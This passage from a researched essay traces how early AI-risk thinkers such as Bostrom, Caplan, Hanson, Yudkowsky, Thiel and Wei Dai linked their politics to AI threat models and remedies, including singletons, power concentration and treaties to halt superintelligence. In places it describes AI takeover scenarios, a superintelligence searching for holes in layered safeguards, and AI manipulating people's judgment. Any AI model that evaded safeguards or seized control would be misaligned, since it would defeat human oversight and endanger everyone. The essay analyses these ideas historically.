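| Whimper | A posthuman civilization slowly loses what we value | Competition drives out everyone who spends time on anything unproductive |

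Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among both the bangs and the shrieks. In another shriek, the AI works properly and the trouble is the small group of people behind it. He wrote that the future might then reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers of this superintelligence". He thought the shrieks collectively had substantial probability.

This is power concentration, which Bostrom described in print a year before Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky about it. The word "owners" covers a company as well as a state, but Bostrom didn't consider how a company might come to own such a machine. He gave the scenario only a paragraph, under the heading "Repressive totalitarian global regime".

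Bostrom's "whimper" scenario is closer to structural power. He imagined a future population of uploaded minds and AIs, which can copy themselves almost at once and so evolve very quickly. Some, whom he called hobbyists, spend part of their resources on things they enjoy, while the others put everything into growth. Even if the law protects everyone's property perfectly, the hobbyists' share of total wealth keeps falling. For example, if the two groups start with equal wealth, with invented growth rates of 3% a year for the hobbyists and 5% for the others, the hobbyists will own about 13% after a century and 0.3% after three. If the law doesn't protect their property, they may die out.

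In Bostrom's scenario, nobody uses force or plans the result, so a strict libertarian would have trouble saying who did wrong. Bostrom proposed taxing the minds that have no hobbies, but pointed out that this works only if the tax reaches everyone, since untaxed societies would outgrow taxed ones. He didn't connect the scenario to ordinary workers or firms, but critics accuse early AI risk thinkers of missing the same mechanism.

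His policies differed from More's as much as his worries did. He wanted an international framework for reducing existential risks and accepted that a powerful country might have to attack one that refused to regulate a sufficiently dangerous technology. His example was nanotechnology. He thought the need to save humanity would override the usual rule against violating national sovereignty.

### One decision-maker at the top

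Bostrom calls an authority that could levy such a tax a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify, and perhaps a moral code that everyone followed and enforced would too. A singleton needn't interfere much in daily life, and the people under it could have as many different aims as citizens of a liberal democracy.

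A good singleton could stop arms races. It could also stop a race to colonize space, which a model by Hanson suggests would use up the resources the colonists were racing for. Hanson is an economist who generally likes markets, but his politics didn't prevent him from describing ruinous competition.

A singleton could also prevent "a single state (or elite group, or an individual)" from using a lead in superintelligence to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom recognized that a group that seized everything would itself be a singleton, but he answered that people could set one up in advance on fairer terms. He didn't explain how to make sure the fairer singleton came first.

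He also described the dangers of a singleton. A country with a ruinous government may lose people to its neighbors, copy their ideas or be invaded, all of which limit the damage. A bad singleton would face none of these limits and might use surveillance and mind control to last forever. He noted that wide use of cryptography might make the more centralized kinds of singleton harder to create, which is roughly what the cypherpunks had hoped for. He still thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

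"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity has not drawn one so far. In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't care about getting caught, there would be more than 7,000 such people, and the world has only about 550 cities with over a million inhabitants. Persuading half of them to change their minds would still leave far too many.

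Bostrom considered ordinary remedies, such as censorship, deterrence and control of materials, and thought each would fail in some cases. Two remedies were more general:

1. *Preventive policing* so effective that a state can stop any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
2. *Global governance* strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to cheat.

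To show what intense policing might look like, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer. He calculated that monitoring everyone, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Den Otter had tried to make such schemes sound absurd by comparing the Sysop to a government chip in everybody's head.

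The paper barely discusses the possible harms of either remedy. Bostrom explained that readers already knew about them and that omitting them didn't mean he thought them minor. That is reasonable for one paper, but such thorough policing would also give its operators the kind of control he had warned about in 2002.

Bostrom is a difficulty for critics who blame libertarianism for the neglect of structural power, because he wasn't a libertarian and other critics make a similar complaint about him. Bell and Taillandier think his proposals mostly reproduce the existing international order. They cite a later paper in which he, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn expected AI to leave economic elites and powerful states better off. The three argued that anyone who dislikes shifts toward concentrated wealth and power should therefore value continuity. Continuity protects people from a sudden seizure of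 power, but it also preserves existing inequality.

### A state that no longer needs its people

Drexler had already warned about governments with advanced machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He observed that rulers have always needed workers because their power depended on human labor, yet totalitarian states had still killed millions of their own citizens. Self-replicating machines and AI, he argued, would make workers unnecessary and mass killing easy. He feared that totalitarian states might then get rid of their people altogether.

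Bell and Taillandier place Drexler among the libertarian futurists who thought the free market was the most efficient way to coordinate society. This makes him the best example of what the wariness reading predicts. Two years before the first issue of *Extropy*, he already distrusted central power and was warning about its use of automated machines.

His remedy was less libertarian. He doubted that a worldwide ban would hold, since one cheating state could gain a decisive advantage. He wanted cooperating democracies to reach the technology first and build defenses against its misuse. In this part of his book, the danger comes from states, and companies matter mainly as places where the technology might develop.

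Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, reached a different remedy from a similar fear. Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, a Serbian astronomer, invited him to write about totalitarianism for a book in which most of the other authors were natural scientists, according to his Econlib (2005) post. The result was "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). His argument goes like this:

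1. Totalitarian governments rarely fell because they governed badly. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved.
2. They softened when a dictator died and the successor no longer believed in the system. Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev are his examples.
3. Successors lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.
4. A regime could shut out the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might lose a war.
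5. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and nothing to compare itself with, so it could last indefinitely.

Caplan worried about technologies that helped with step 2. He thought better surveillance would matter little, because ordinary dissidents were never the main threat to such regimes. Brain scans that exposed secret doubters inside the ruling party would matter much more, as would longer lives, since a dictator who never ages needs no successor. This conclusion is awkward for transhumanists, but Caplan thought it would be mad to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of tyranny.

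He gave probabilities for a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts at least a thousand more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
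| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers don't fit his text very well. If a single country would mean a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of ending up with a single country can't exceed 20%. Yet he also wrote that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries, which, taken at face value, should have put the overall risk above 12%. The claims are consistent only if most of the world governments he expected would be looser than a single country.

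Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government to deal with global risks could easily be helping to create a worse risk. He may have had Bostrom, his editor, in mind. In a footnote, Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the current system does. Bostrom had also suggested that a country could use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

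The writer on this subject who most feared tyranny dismissed the idea that AI could bring it about because he believed that secrets leak quickly, not for political reasons.

Caplan made a similar judgment in March 2016, when Yudkowsky asked which step of the argument for fearing AI he rejected. Caplan agreed that AIs wouldn't automatically be nice, and that one built to make paperclips might kill people without hating them. He denied that AI was likely to improve very fast, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. He found dangerous AIs plausible, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". He worried about such AIs no more than about the nasty governments that already exist.

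The reply closely fits the libertarian stereotype, since it treats the machine as dangerous because the state made it. But Caplan's own chapter gave him a reason to be more worried. If a regime is vulnerable to officials who secretly stop believing, a government staffed by AIs that always obey would not have that weakness. He had considered brain scans, drugs and genetic engineering as ways to produce loyal officials, but didn't apply the idea to AI. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites his chapter and treats the subject as one of the world's serious problems.

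In his chapter, Caplan recommended "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government" and argued that parents who choose their children's genes will make many different choices, while a government would choose conformity. The chapter doesn't discuss the role of companies, including what would happen if two firms sold nearly all the genes.

### Hanson on firms that take over the world

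In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine investing in UberTool Corp, a company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge with costs so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

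Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson argued that if any group could have pulled far ahead by improving its own tools, it was Engelbart's, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so one team can't get very far alone.

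Next, he listed about fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead grows when success depends on a few big design choices, and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when firms share standards or own shares in each other, and when antitrust law stops anyone from winning too much. He advised people who feared that one winner would dominate to strengthen whatever shrinks the lead.

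Yudkowsky agreed with the list but objected to the post's use of "friendliness", which he took to describe an AI's values and behavior. A mind more powerful than all its rivals could be perfectly Friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about. He added more factors, including "trust-busting", in which competitors or an outside authority limit a competitor's power or market share. He described this as a subject that others who think about these topics often focus on, while he focused on how quickly an AI could feed its improvements back into itself.

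The exchange with Hanson is closer to a clean test than the one with Hibbard, because Hanson wasn't demanding a law. Yudkowsky knew about limits on market power, mentioned them without hostility, and set them aside because he thought speed mattered more, which supports the technical reading. He also wrote that he would be highly skeptical of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan wouldn't be thinking about cash flow, but the leading AI companies talk about both the plan and the returns.

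Hanson's doubt that one team could pull far ahead resembles Hayek's doubt that a planner could run an economy. Hanson and Caplan, the free-market economists in the argument, were slower than others to believe that one private project could outpace the rest of the world. This is evidence against the idea that libertarian politics influenced the choice of threat model by making people quicker to believe this.

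So far, events have been kinder to Hanson on this point, though the feedback that Yudkowsky stressed has recently become important.

In his 2009 blog post "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson applied the same outlook to the AIs themselves. He had just attended a workshop where most experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared the question to choosing a country to live in. People would look for low prices, a use for their skills, and protection against theft and violence, he argued, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. He wanted robots to be as capable as possible and to obey a law that humans shared. Once robots had far surpassed people, humans would be like retirees in a foreign country, living on their savings and needing only respect for their property. If the robots relied on the same law to keep peace among themselves, they would have a reason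 not to break it.

Hanson's argument has two weaknesses. First, powerful groups have often kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from weaker neighbors, as European settlers in America did, so robots could respect one another's property and still take humans'. Second, people need savings to retire on, and secure property rights would not help someone who owned nothing when robots took over the work. This is the structural problem again, and Hanson's premises obscure it more than they solve it.

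Hanson's 2018 reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, isn't simple anti-statism either, since he concluded that people should make governing institutions work better, to get their benefits with fewer drawbacks. He noted that Bostrom had spent years pointing out future problems that more governance could help with, and called for an equal search for new problems that more governance might cause. He also hadn't seen any data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and quoted Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend.

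### Voluntary cooperation or a global guardian

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute set out the most developed libertarian alternative in *Gaming the Future* (2022). Peterson founded the institute with Drexler, and Miller, a computer scientist, wrote with Drexler in the 1980s about running computer systems as markets. The book treats civilization as an existing superintelligence made up of people who pursue different goals and cooperate because it benefits them. It argues against having a single controller, human or machine.

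Their remedies are mostly technical. They want computer systems in which each program gets only the permissions it needs, contracts that software can enforce, and defenses in which many parties watch each other. AIs would join this system as new participants. The proposal doesn't depend on getting any AI's values right or on finding a trustworthy government. It does need the participants to stay roughly balanced, which voluntary trade doesn't guarantee, as Bostrom's example of the hobbyists shows.

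Ben Goertzel, who had taken part in Hibbard's argument with Yudkowsky, suggested almost the opposite in 2011 and 2012. He asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with a worldwide surveillance system and control over large numbers of robots. It would prevent catastrophes and stop anyone from creating a more advanced AI until people understood the subject better. After a fixed time, perhaps two centuries, it would have to give up power. Goertzel presented the idea as worth studying and didn't claim to know how to build such a machine safely.

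Goertzel's Nanny resembles the Sysop, except that it is temporary and exists to delay superintelligence. On its own, it is a misleading guide to his politics. Bell and Taillandier cite him among the libertarian transhumanists for a 2015 paper that criticized plans to leave AI to an elite vanguard. He later started a project for decentralized AI, partly to keep a few large companies from controlling the technology.

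Hughes wanted democratic government to do this sort of work. His democratic transhumanism combined radical enhancement with public regulation of its safety and fair access to its benefits. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a 2008 talk to researchers on catastrophic risks, he admitted that he had written an essay advocating world government when applying to college thirty years earlier and had never really changed his mind.

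Hughes told the audience that it had a "strong libertarian bias", citing a remark that morning by "Anders" (probably Sandberg) that the risks of government were quite severe. He replied that anarchy has risks too. He called for a standing United Nations army, a tax on currency trading to pay for international institutions, and worldwide licensing of machines that print DNA. Hughes said that if "Eliezer in his wisdom" built some kind of supercomputer, the public would have a right to keep it from going to North Korea.

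His comparison of the two risks was careless. He claimed that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than the absence of government affected people in Somalia, but Caplan's chapter puts the Soviet death toll at about 20 million. He also gave the libertarians a better reply, that they feared an imaginary world tyranny while the actual United Nations couldn't stop the killing in Darfur.

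Hughes's talk contains no warning about corporate power. He discusses banks, trade and international cooperation in space, but he blames dictators, weak treaties and the Bush administration. Hughes is a democratic socialist, and he was complaining about libertarian bias to the people he thought biased, yet he didn't mention corporate power, the danger critics say this bias concealed. He had only one talk, and its subject was global government, but libertarians who left corporate power out of short pieces on other subjects deserve the same allowance.

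### Does politics predict the threat or the remedy?

| Person | Politics | Main feared outcome | Remedy | Corporate power named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More, 1990s | Libertarian, close to anarchist | Restrictions on progress | Free individuals and markets | As something people may join or leave |
| Drexler, 1986 | Leans libertarian | States that no longer need people; runaway replicators | Cooperating democracies take the lead and build defenses | Hardly; he worries about states |
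| Caplan, 2008–2016 | Libertarian | Permanent world tyranny | Many separate countries | No |
| Hanson, 2008–2018 | Market-minded economist | Badly designed control of the future | Shared law, trade, better institutions | Yes, as an imaginary firm he thinks unlikely |
| Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, 2022 | Lean libertarian | A single controller | Voluntary cooperation and secure computing | As one possible controller |
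| Yudkowsky, 2000–2004 | Libertarian background, hard to place | A misaligned superintelligence | One AI that serves everyone | As a cause of accidents |
| Bostrom, 2002–2019 | Liberal | Any permanent loss of humanity's potential | Global governance or a good singleton | Briefly, as "owners" |
| Goertzel, 2011–2012 | Mixed | Dangerous technology that nobody yet understands | A temporary AI guardian | Yes, in later projects |
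| Hughes, 2008 | Democratic socialist | Disasters that no country can handle alone | Democratic world government | Not in the talk |
| Hibbard, 2003 | Wanted public control of AI | AI that serves only its owners | Regulation by elected government | Yes, as the main danger |

These thinkers' politics are least useful for predicting who put misalignment first. Yudkowsky did, and his views in those years fit no party. Bostrom was not a libertarian but took misalignment very seriously, while Caplan and Hanson, who liked markets more than he did, thought the danger exaggerated. Belief in a sudden leap to superintelligence is a much better predictor. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought such a leap likely enough to plan for, while Caplan, Hanson and Hibbard did not.

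It is somewhat better at predicting which human actors these thinkers feared. Drexler and Caplan wrote about states, while Hibbard, who wanted the government to act, feared companies at least as much. Hughes and Bostrom fit the pattern less well, since Hughes said little about companies and Bostrom twice listed an oppressive world government as a danger. The column on corporate power gives the neglect reading some support, because nobody in the first five rows treats a company that grows by selling things as a serious danger in itself, and most people in the other rows don't either.

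Of these writers' views on AI, their remedies follow their politics most closely. More, Caplan, Hanson, and Miller and colleagues all wanted many centers of decision-making and were friendly to markets, while Bostrom, Hughes and Hibbard wanted stronger public authority. This is unsurprising, since a proposal for world government is a political opinion, unlike a forecast about AI. The comparison is also partly circular, because the easiest way to learn that a writer is libertarian is to read their proposals.

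Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, helps show what the table leaves out. It divides proposals into actions by society, external limits on an AI, and limits built into its design. The people in the table offer many proposals of the first kind and some of the third, but none of them relies mainly on confinement, which means keeping an AI cut off from the world, or on giving up the research, as Joy wanted. Both ideas had supporters with varied politics, so adding them would probably weaken the link between politics and remedy.

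Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey treats the AI as the source of the catastrophe, so it has no category for measures against an owner, such as breaking up a company or spreading its shares among the public. Its readers would find Hanson's argument for relying on law and Goertzel's proposal for a Nanny AI, but few ideas about who should own the machines.

The table is weak evidence. Four of the five market-friendly rows propose a decentralized remedy, and none of the other five does. By chance, all four would fall on the market-friendly side about one time in 42. Counting Goertzel as market-friendly, as Bell and Taillandier do, makes it one in 14, and also counting Yudkowsky, because of his libertarian background, makes it one in six. These odds also assume that the cases are independent and randomly drawn, but Drexler, Miller and Peterson worked together for years, Caplan thanked Hanson for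 his help, and everyone in the table was included for holding a distinctive view.

A fairer sample would start from a list made for another purpose, such as the speakers at a Foresight conference or the authors whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite. Whoever classified their politics would need to use writing that doesn't mention AI.

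## Thinkers and funders who changed position over time

Two people who disagree about AI usually also differ in training, temperament and country, any of which could explain the disagreement. When one person changes position over twenty years, their background stays the same, which leaves fewer possible explanations. Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and Wei Dai all changed their positions a great deal. Max More hardly changed his, though he lived through the same progress in AI, so that progress can't have forced everyone to change.

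### How Yudkowsky came to want a treaty

In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. He explained the politics behind such remarks in 2011 in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. He called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a "government-distrusting minarchist", meaning someone who wants only a minimal state. He wrote that his libertarianism rested mainly on a factual belief that about 90% of the time a government acts on a bright idea, somebody botches it or the side effects do more harm than good. He added that he wouldn't be a libertarian in a world where policies usually worked.

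This kind of libertarianism allows exceptions more easily than most. Someone who thinks all taxation is theft must reject even good government programs, whereas Yudkowsky only had to decide that leaving people alone was worse than government intervention. An intervention with a one-in-ten chance of success looks attractive to someone who expects everyone to die without it.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky guessed that Soviet leaders were committed to communism first, and approved the doctrine that the right upbringing could make people unselfish because communism would work better if it were true. Many assume instead that this belief led people to communism. Critics suspect that Yudkowsky similarly disliked regulation first and came up with technical reasons why it couldn't work afterward.

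Yudkowsky publicly reversed his position on regulation in March 2023. In his *TIME* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs and told governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A critic objected that treaties bind the countries that sign them, but Yudkowsky wanted to strike countries that hadn't signed. He granted that this would be extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He added that he didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

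MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, now works on the details of stopping superintelligence development. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher conceded that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, one of the objections Yudkowsky himself had made to regulation in 2001. A month after the paper, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

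| Yudkowsky's view of | 2001 to 2004 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a misaligned superintelligence would do | Kill everyone | Kill everyone |
| Who will be able to build one | In the end, one hacker in a basement | For now, projects that spend billions on chips |
| Whether researchers can align it in time | Yes, if a brilliant and careful team gets there first | No, with anything like current methods |
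| Whether a ban could hold | No; critics should try abolishing nuclear weapons first | Possibly; treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons |

Eliezer Yudkowsky kept his threat model but changed his remedy from a small team solving the problem to government action. Much of this change is due to new circumstances. A ban that must eventually catch every hacker with a good computer is hopeless, but by 2023 the leading models needed warehouses full of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. His technical beliefs also changed. According to Mindplex, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because engineers grow today's models by training and can't inspect how they work, which left him without an alternative to government.

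Yudkowsky's use of nuclear weapons as an example is harder to explain this way. He recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026) that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Most of that history was already known in 2001, when he cited nuclear weapons as evidence that bans fail. He could answer that he was then talking about abolishing a technology and is now talking about containing one. Even so, he seems to have read the record pessimistically when he disliked bans and optimistically when he needed one. This is modest evidence that politics influenced his early belief that nobody could stop AI, but not that it produced his fear of AI.

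Yudkowsky still reasons like a libertarian. His 2026 essay defends a ban on building superintelligence much as a minarchist would defend the law against murder. He wrote it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and argued that only force "that has the shape of law" could solve the problem, meaning force that applies to everyone and that people can predict and avoid. In his view, Altman should know exactly what the law forbids and have nothing else to fear. For almost everybody else, he argued, the ban adds one small item to the list of things they may not do.

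Axio, who attended Yudkowsky's first public talk around 2001, thinks Yudkowsky has changed less than this history suggests. In *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, Axio recalls an audience of five who enjoyed arguing with him about the Sysop, a single machine that would control everything. In Axio's view, Yudkowsky has gone from wanting that machine to wanting no machine at all, but is still an absolutist. That is a fair description of his remedies, but anyone who believes that a single mistake will kill everyone has a reason to reject half measures, whatever their temperament.

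### A libertarian argument for shutting AI down

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares worked out how a strict libertarian could reach the same position. If a neighbor's factory spreads lead dust over your house, many libertarians would say the neighbor may run the factory but must pay for the damage. If the possible damage exceeds what the neighbor owns, the neighbor should have to buy insurance. Otherwise the neighbor keeps the gains and leaves other people with the losses, which Soares considers a form of theft.

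Ordinary insurance can't cover the end of the world, because nobody would be left to collect. So an AI company should pay people in advance for the risk it takes with their lives. To use invented numbers, if a company imposes a 1% chance of death on eight billion people who each value their life at $1 million, it owes each person $10,000. The total is $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that, so it would have to stop.

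Soares would like people to enforce this without a state, by refusing to trade with companies that don't pay. He doubts that anyone could organize such a boycott, so he calls for governments to impose a shutdown. He says he spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect government intervention to work. The research "hasn't panned out", so he turned to governments "as a last resort".

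This is unusually direct testimony for the technical reading, because Soares describes changing his remedy without changing his politics. His argument also matters for the neglect reading, because it covers only companies that might kill people. His principles let him demand that the AI industry close, but give him no grounds to object to who owns it. A company that put most of a country out of work by selling a better service would owe nothing, because libertarians don't count losing a job to a competitor as damage.

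### Peter Thiel's money and his second thoughts

Thiel, who co-founded the payment company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, put up $100,000 in matching funds for the Singularity Institute in 2006. In a 2013 fundraiser, MIRI told supporters that he would add three dollars for every dollar in gifts of $5,000 or more, up to $250,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000. Only four donors have given more, led by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million. But the list classes the foundation as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

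Thiel described his politics in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009), published during the years when he was giving. He wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible" and that libertarians should stop trying to win elections and look for an escape from politics. He saw a "deadly race between politics and technology" and named the internet, spaceflight, and cities on the open sea as technologies that might open new space for freedom. He didn't include AI, although he was funding an institute that expected it to transform the world. He also expressed no worry that a government might use AI to rule.

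That worry came later, once AI worked. On 31 January 2018, in a discussion that Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) describes, Thiel said "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." He explained that cryptocurrencies spread power out and that AI depends on collecting data about everybody. In a speech the next year, which Boing Boing (2019) quotes, he compared AI and its central databases to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. The wariness reading predicts that libertarians will turn to the concentration of power when usable AI comes into view, and Thiel did so almost on cue. (He also had money at stake, since his venture fund had recently bought bitcoin, and Palantir sells governments the means to search large databases.)

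Peter Thiel lost patience with the Singularity Institute. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of a talk he gave at the Oxford Union that January. He said the institute had wanted faster progress with a little care, but by 2015 its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI, and he felt they had gone from "transhumanism to Luddite". He saw confirmation in Yudkowsky's April 2022 announcement that humanity wouldn't solve alignment and should aim to die with dignity.

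Thiel remembers the early years as more optimistic than they were. He said that around 2003 people still told a mostly utopian story about AI, but in 2004 Yudkowsky was writing that well-meaning researchers would probably kill everyone by accident. The institute Thiel funded already feared human extinction, and at the time it still planned to build AI itself, a plan it later gave up.

The order of events doesn't quite fit solution aversion, although Thiel might look like its clearest case among these thinkers. He dates his disappointment to 2015, eight years before Yudkowsky called for a treaty. He also hasn't clearly denied the danger. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a transcript of his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he said that a company might promise to be careful and then cut corners, and that he found the frightening story about AI "way more compelling" than the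 hopeful one. He disliked the people who told it but thought they were "winning the arguments". He objected to their proposed solution, global control over computing power, which to him "sounds even worse".

By September 2025 Thiel had turned this objection into a theory of the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports on four private talks he gave in San Francisco, in which he introduced himself as a "humble classical liberal". Leaving aside the theology, he argued that people who fear a global catastrophe demand a global authority to protect them from it, and that whoever captures that authority rules everyone, with no rival left to resist. He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

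The charge doesn't fit Bostrom or Yudkowsky very well. Bostrom has argued for much stronger global governance, but he has also said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built machine intelligence. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence but denies that this requires a world government. Caplan had made much the same charge in 2008, without referring to the Antichrist.

Thiel's break is good evidence that the libertarian fear of central power is real and can override a shared interest in AI. It supports the wariness reading in an unexpected way, because he ended up warning against the people who were warning about AI. In 2018 and 2019 he described the danger as a state that uses AI, but in the lectures he described it as a state that forbids AI, together with existing international systems such as tax treaties and financial surveillance.

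Self-interest is another possible explanation. In an essay in the religious magazine *First Things*, Thiel and Sam Wolfe portray the Antichrist as an administrator who talks about safety and global coordination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that this figure closely resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's investments. The resemblance is real, but Thiel has opposed regulation for thirty years, and people often invest in what they believe in. His principles and financial interests have nearly always favored the same positions, so we can't tell from his conduct which motivates him.

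Thiel and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thinks treaties restrained them without creating a tyranny. Thiel told Rogan that India's first nuclear test, in the 1970s, left governments to choose between an unfair double standard and a world government, and that they avoided both by regulating nuclear power until new plants cost too much to build. He admitted that the resulting stagnation may have kept the world from blowing itself up. By his own account, then, the attempt to control nuclear technology led to lost progress rather than a global state. That loss is serious, but much smaller than the harm he warns about in the lectures.

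### Wei Dai's long pause

Wei Dai began his 1998 proposal for b-money by saying that Timothy May's crypto-anarchy fascinated him. He now thinks humanity may need to stop developing advanced AI for several decades. Probably only governments could enforce such a pause.

His reasons go beyond misalignment. On LessWrong he has listed problems that he thinks researchers may be unable to solve without a long pause, even if AIs never try to take over. One is that nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether AIs can suffer. Another is that AI may become so persuasive that people can't protect their own judgment. He also suggested that AGI (AI that can do nearly everything people can), or the economy that follows it, may by its very structure push power into fewer hands. He thought this problem might have no good solution.

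That last worry is about structural power, which critics say people with a libertarian background overlook. Dai came to it from the cypherpunks, so not everyone with that background overlooks it. But many other people were already discussing it when he raised it in these comments. In 1998 he was interested in escaping governments, and we can infer little from that about whether he would have worried about companies then.

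Dai explains his own path more in terms of philosophy than politics. He says he argued from the start against Yudkowsky's plan to build a Friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly one, and warned that it would probably backfire. He believes it did, by helping to inspire the founding of DeepMind, an AI company in which Thiel invested, and thereby the present AI race. He also thinks Yudkowsky led the field to believe that amateurs could solve deep philosophical questions on the way to building Friendly AI. Dai considers those questions very hard, and sees the shortage of competent philosophers as a sign that civilization isn't ready for advanced AI.

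There are hints that Dai's politics shifted too. He has posted an argument, which an AI model wrote under his direction, that the Enlightenment idea of natural rights has no careful justification and that reformers who trusted it helped bring chaos to China after 1911. Many libertarians base their politics on natural rights. But b-money required only cryptography and people willing to use it, not a theory of rights, so Dai may never have held the view he now criticizes.

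Readers found a weak point in the case for a pause. One replied that people have failed for centuries to ensure that those who act on others' behalf serve the others' interests, so a few more decades may not be enough to prevent power from concentrating. A pause would at least delay the problem, but someone would need the power to enforce it.

### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. All four had been regulars on the Extropians list about 25 years earlier. Mindplex's report of the debate comes from a declared supporter of the transhumanist side who found Yudkowsky's arguments unpersuasive, so it probably favours his opponents.

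Max More did not change his position, and his main concern was still the people who would die of old age because of a delay. Yudkowsky had made the same argument against den Otter in 2000. He and More could now disagree about delay even if they shared the same values, if they had different estimates of how much it would reduce the chance of extinction.

They also disagreed about what safety requires. Some participants defended the "Swiss cheese" model, in which engineers stack several imperfect safeguards so that the holes in one seldom line up with those in the next. If each of five layers stopped 90% of failures, and the layers failed independently, only one failure in 100,000 would get through. Yudkowsky demands much more, which makes sense if a superintelligence would search for the holes, because the layers would then no longer fail independently and their failure rates could not simply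 be multiplied.

Yudkowsky said he would call his treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it against rogue projects started a conventional war. Other participants wanted a "technological immune system", in which people build defenses such as vaccines against engineered diseases and AI lawyers against harmful AIs. Sandberg had preferred a similar idea to the Sysop in 2001. Some also hoped people could keep up with AI by enhancing their own brains, but Yudkowsky doubted it.

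They were therefore divided mostly by their beliefs about how likely the first superintelligence is to be fatal, whether partial safeguards add up, and whether engineers will replace today's opaque models with ones they can read. People who shared a background disagreed on all three questions. Their proposed remedies differed more politically, but the most authoritarian one came from the person who was most afraid. Vita-More told the others that they were all good people but were "not aligned."

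### What four careers can show

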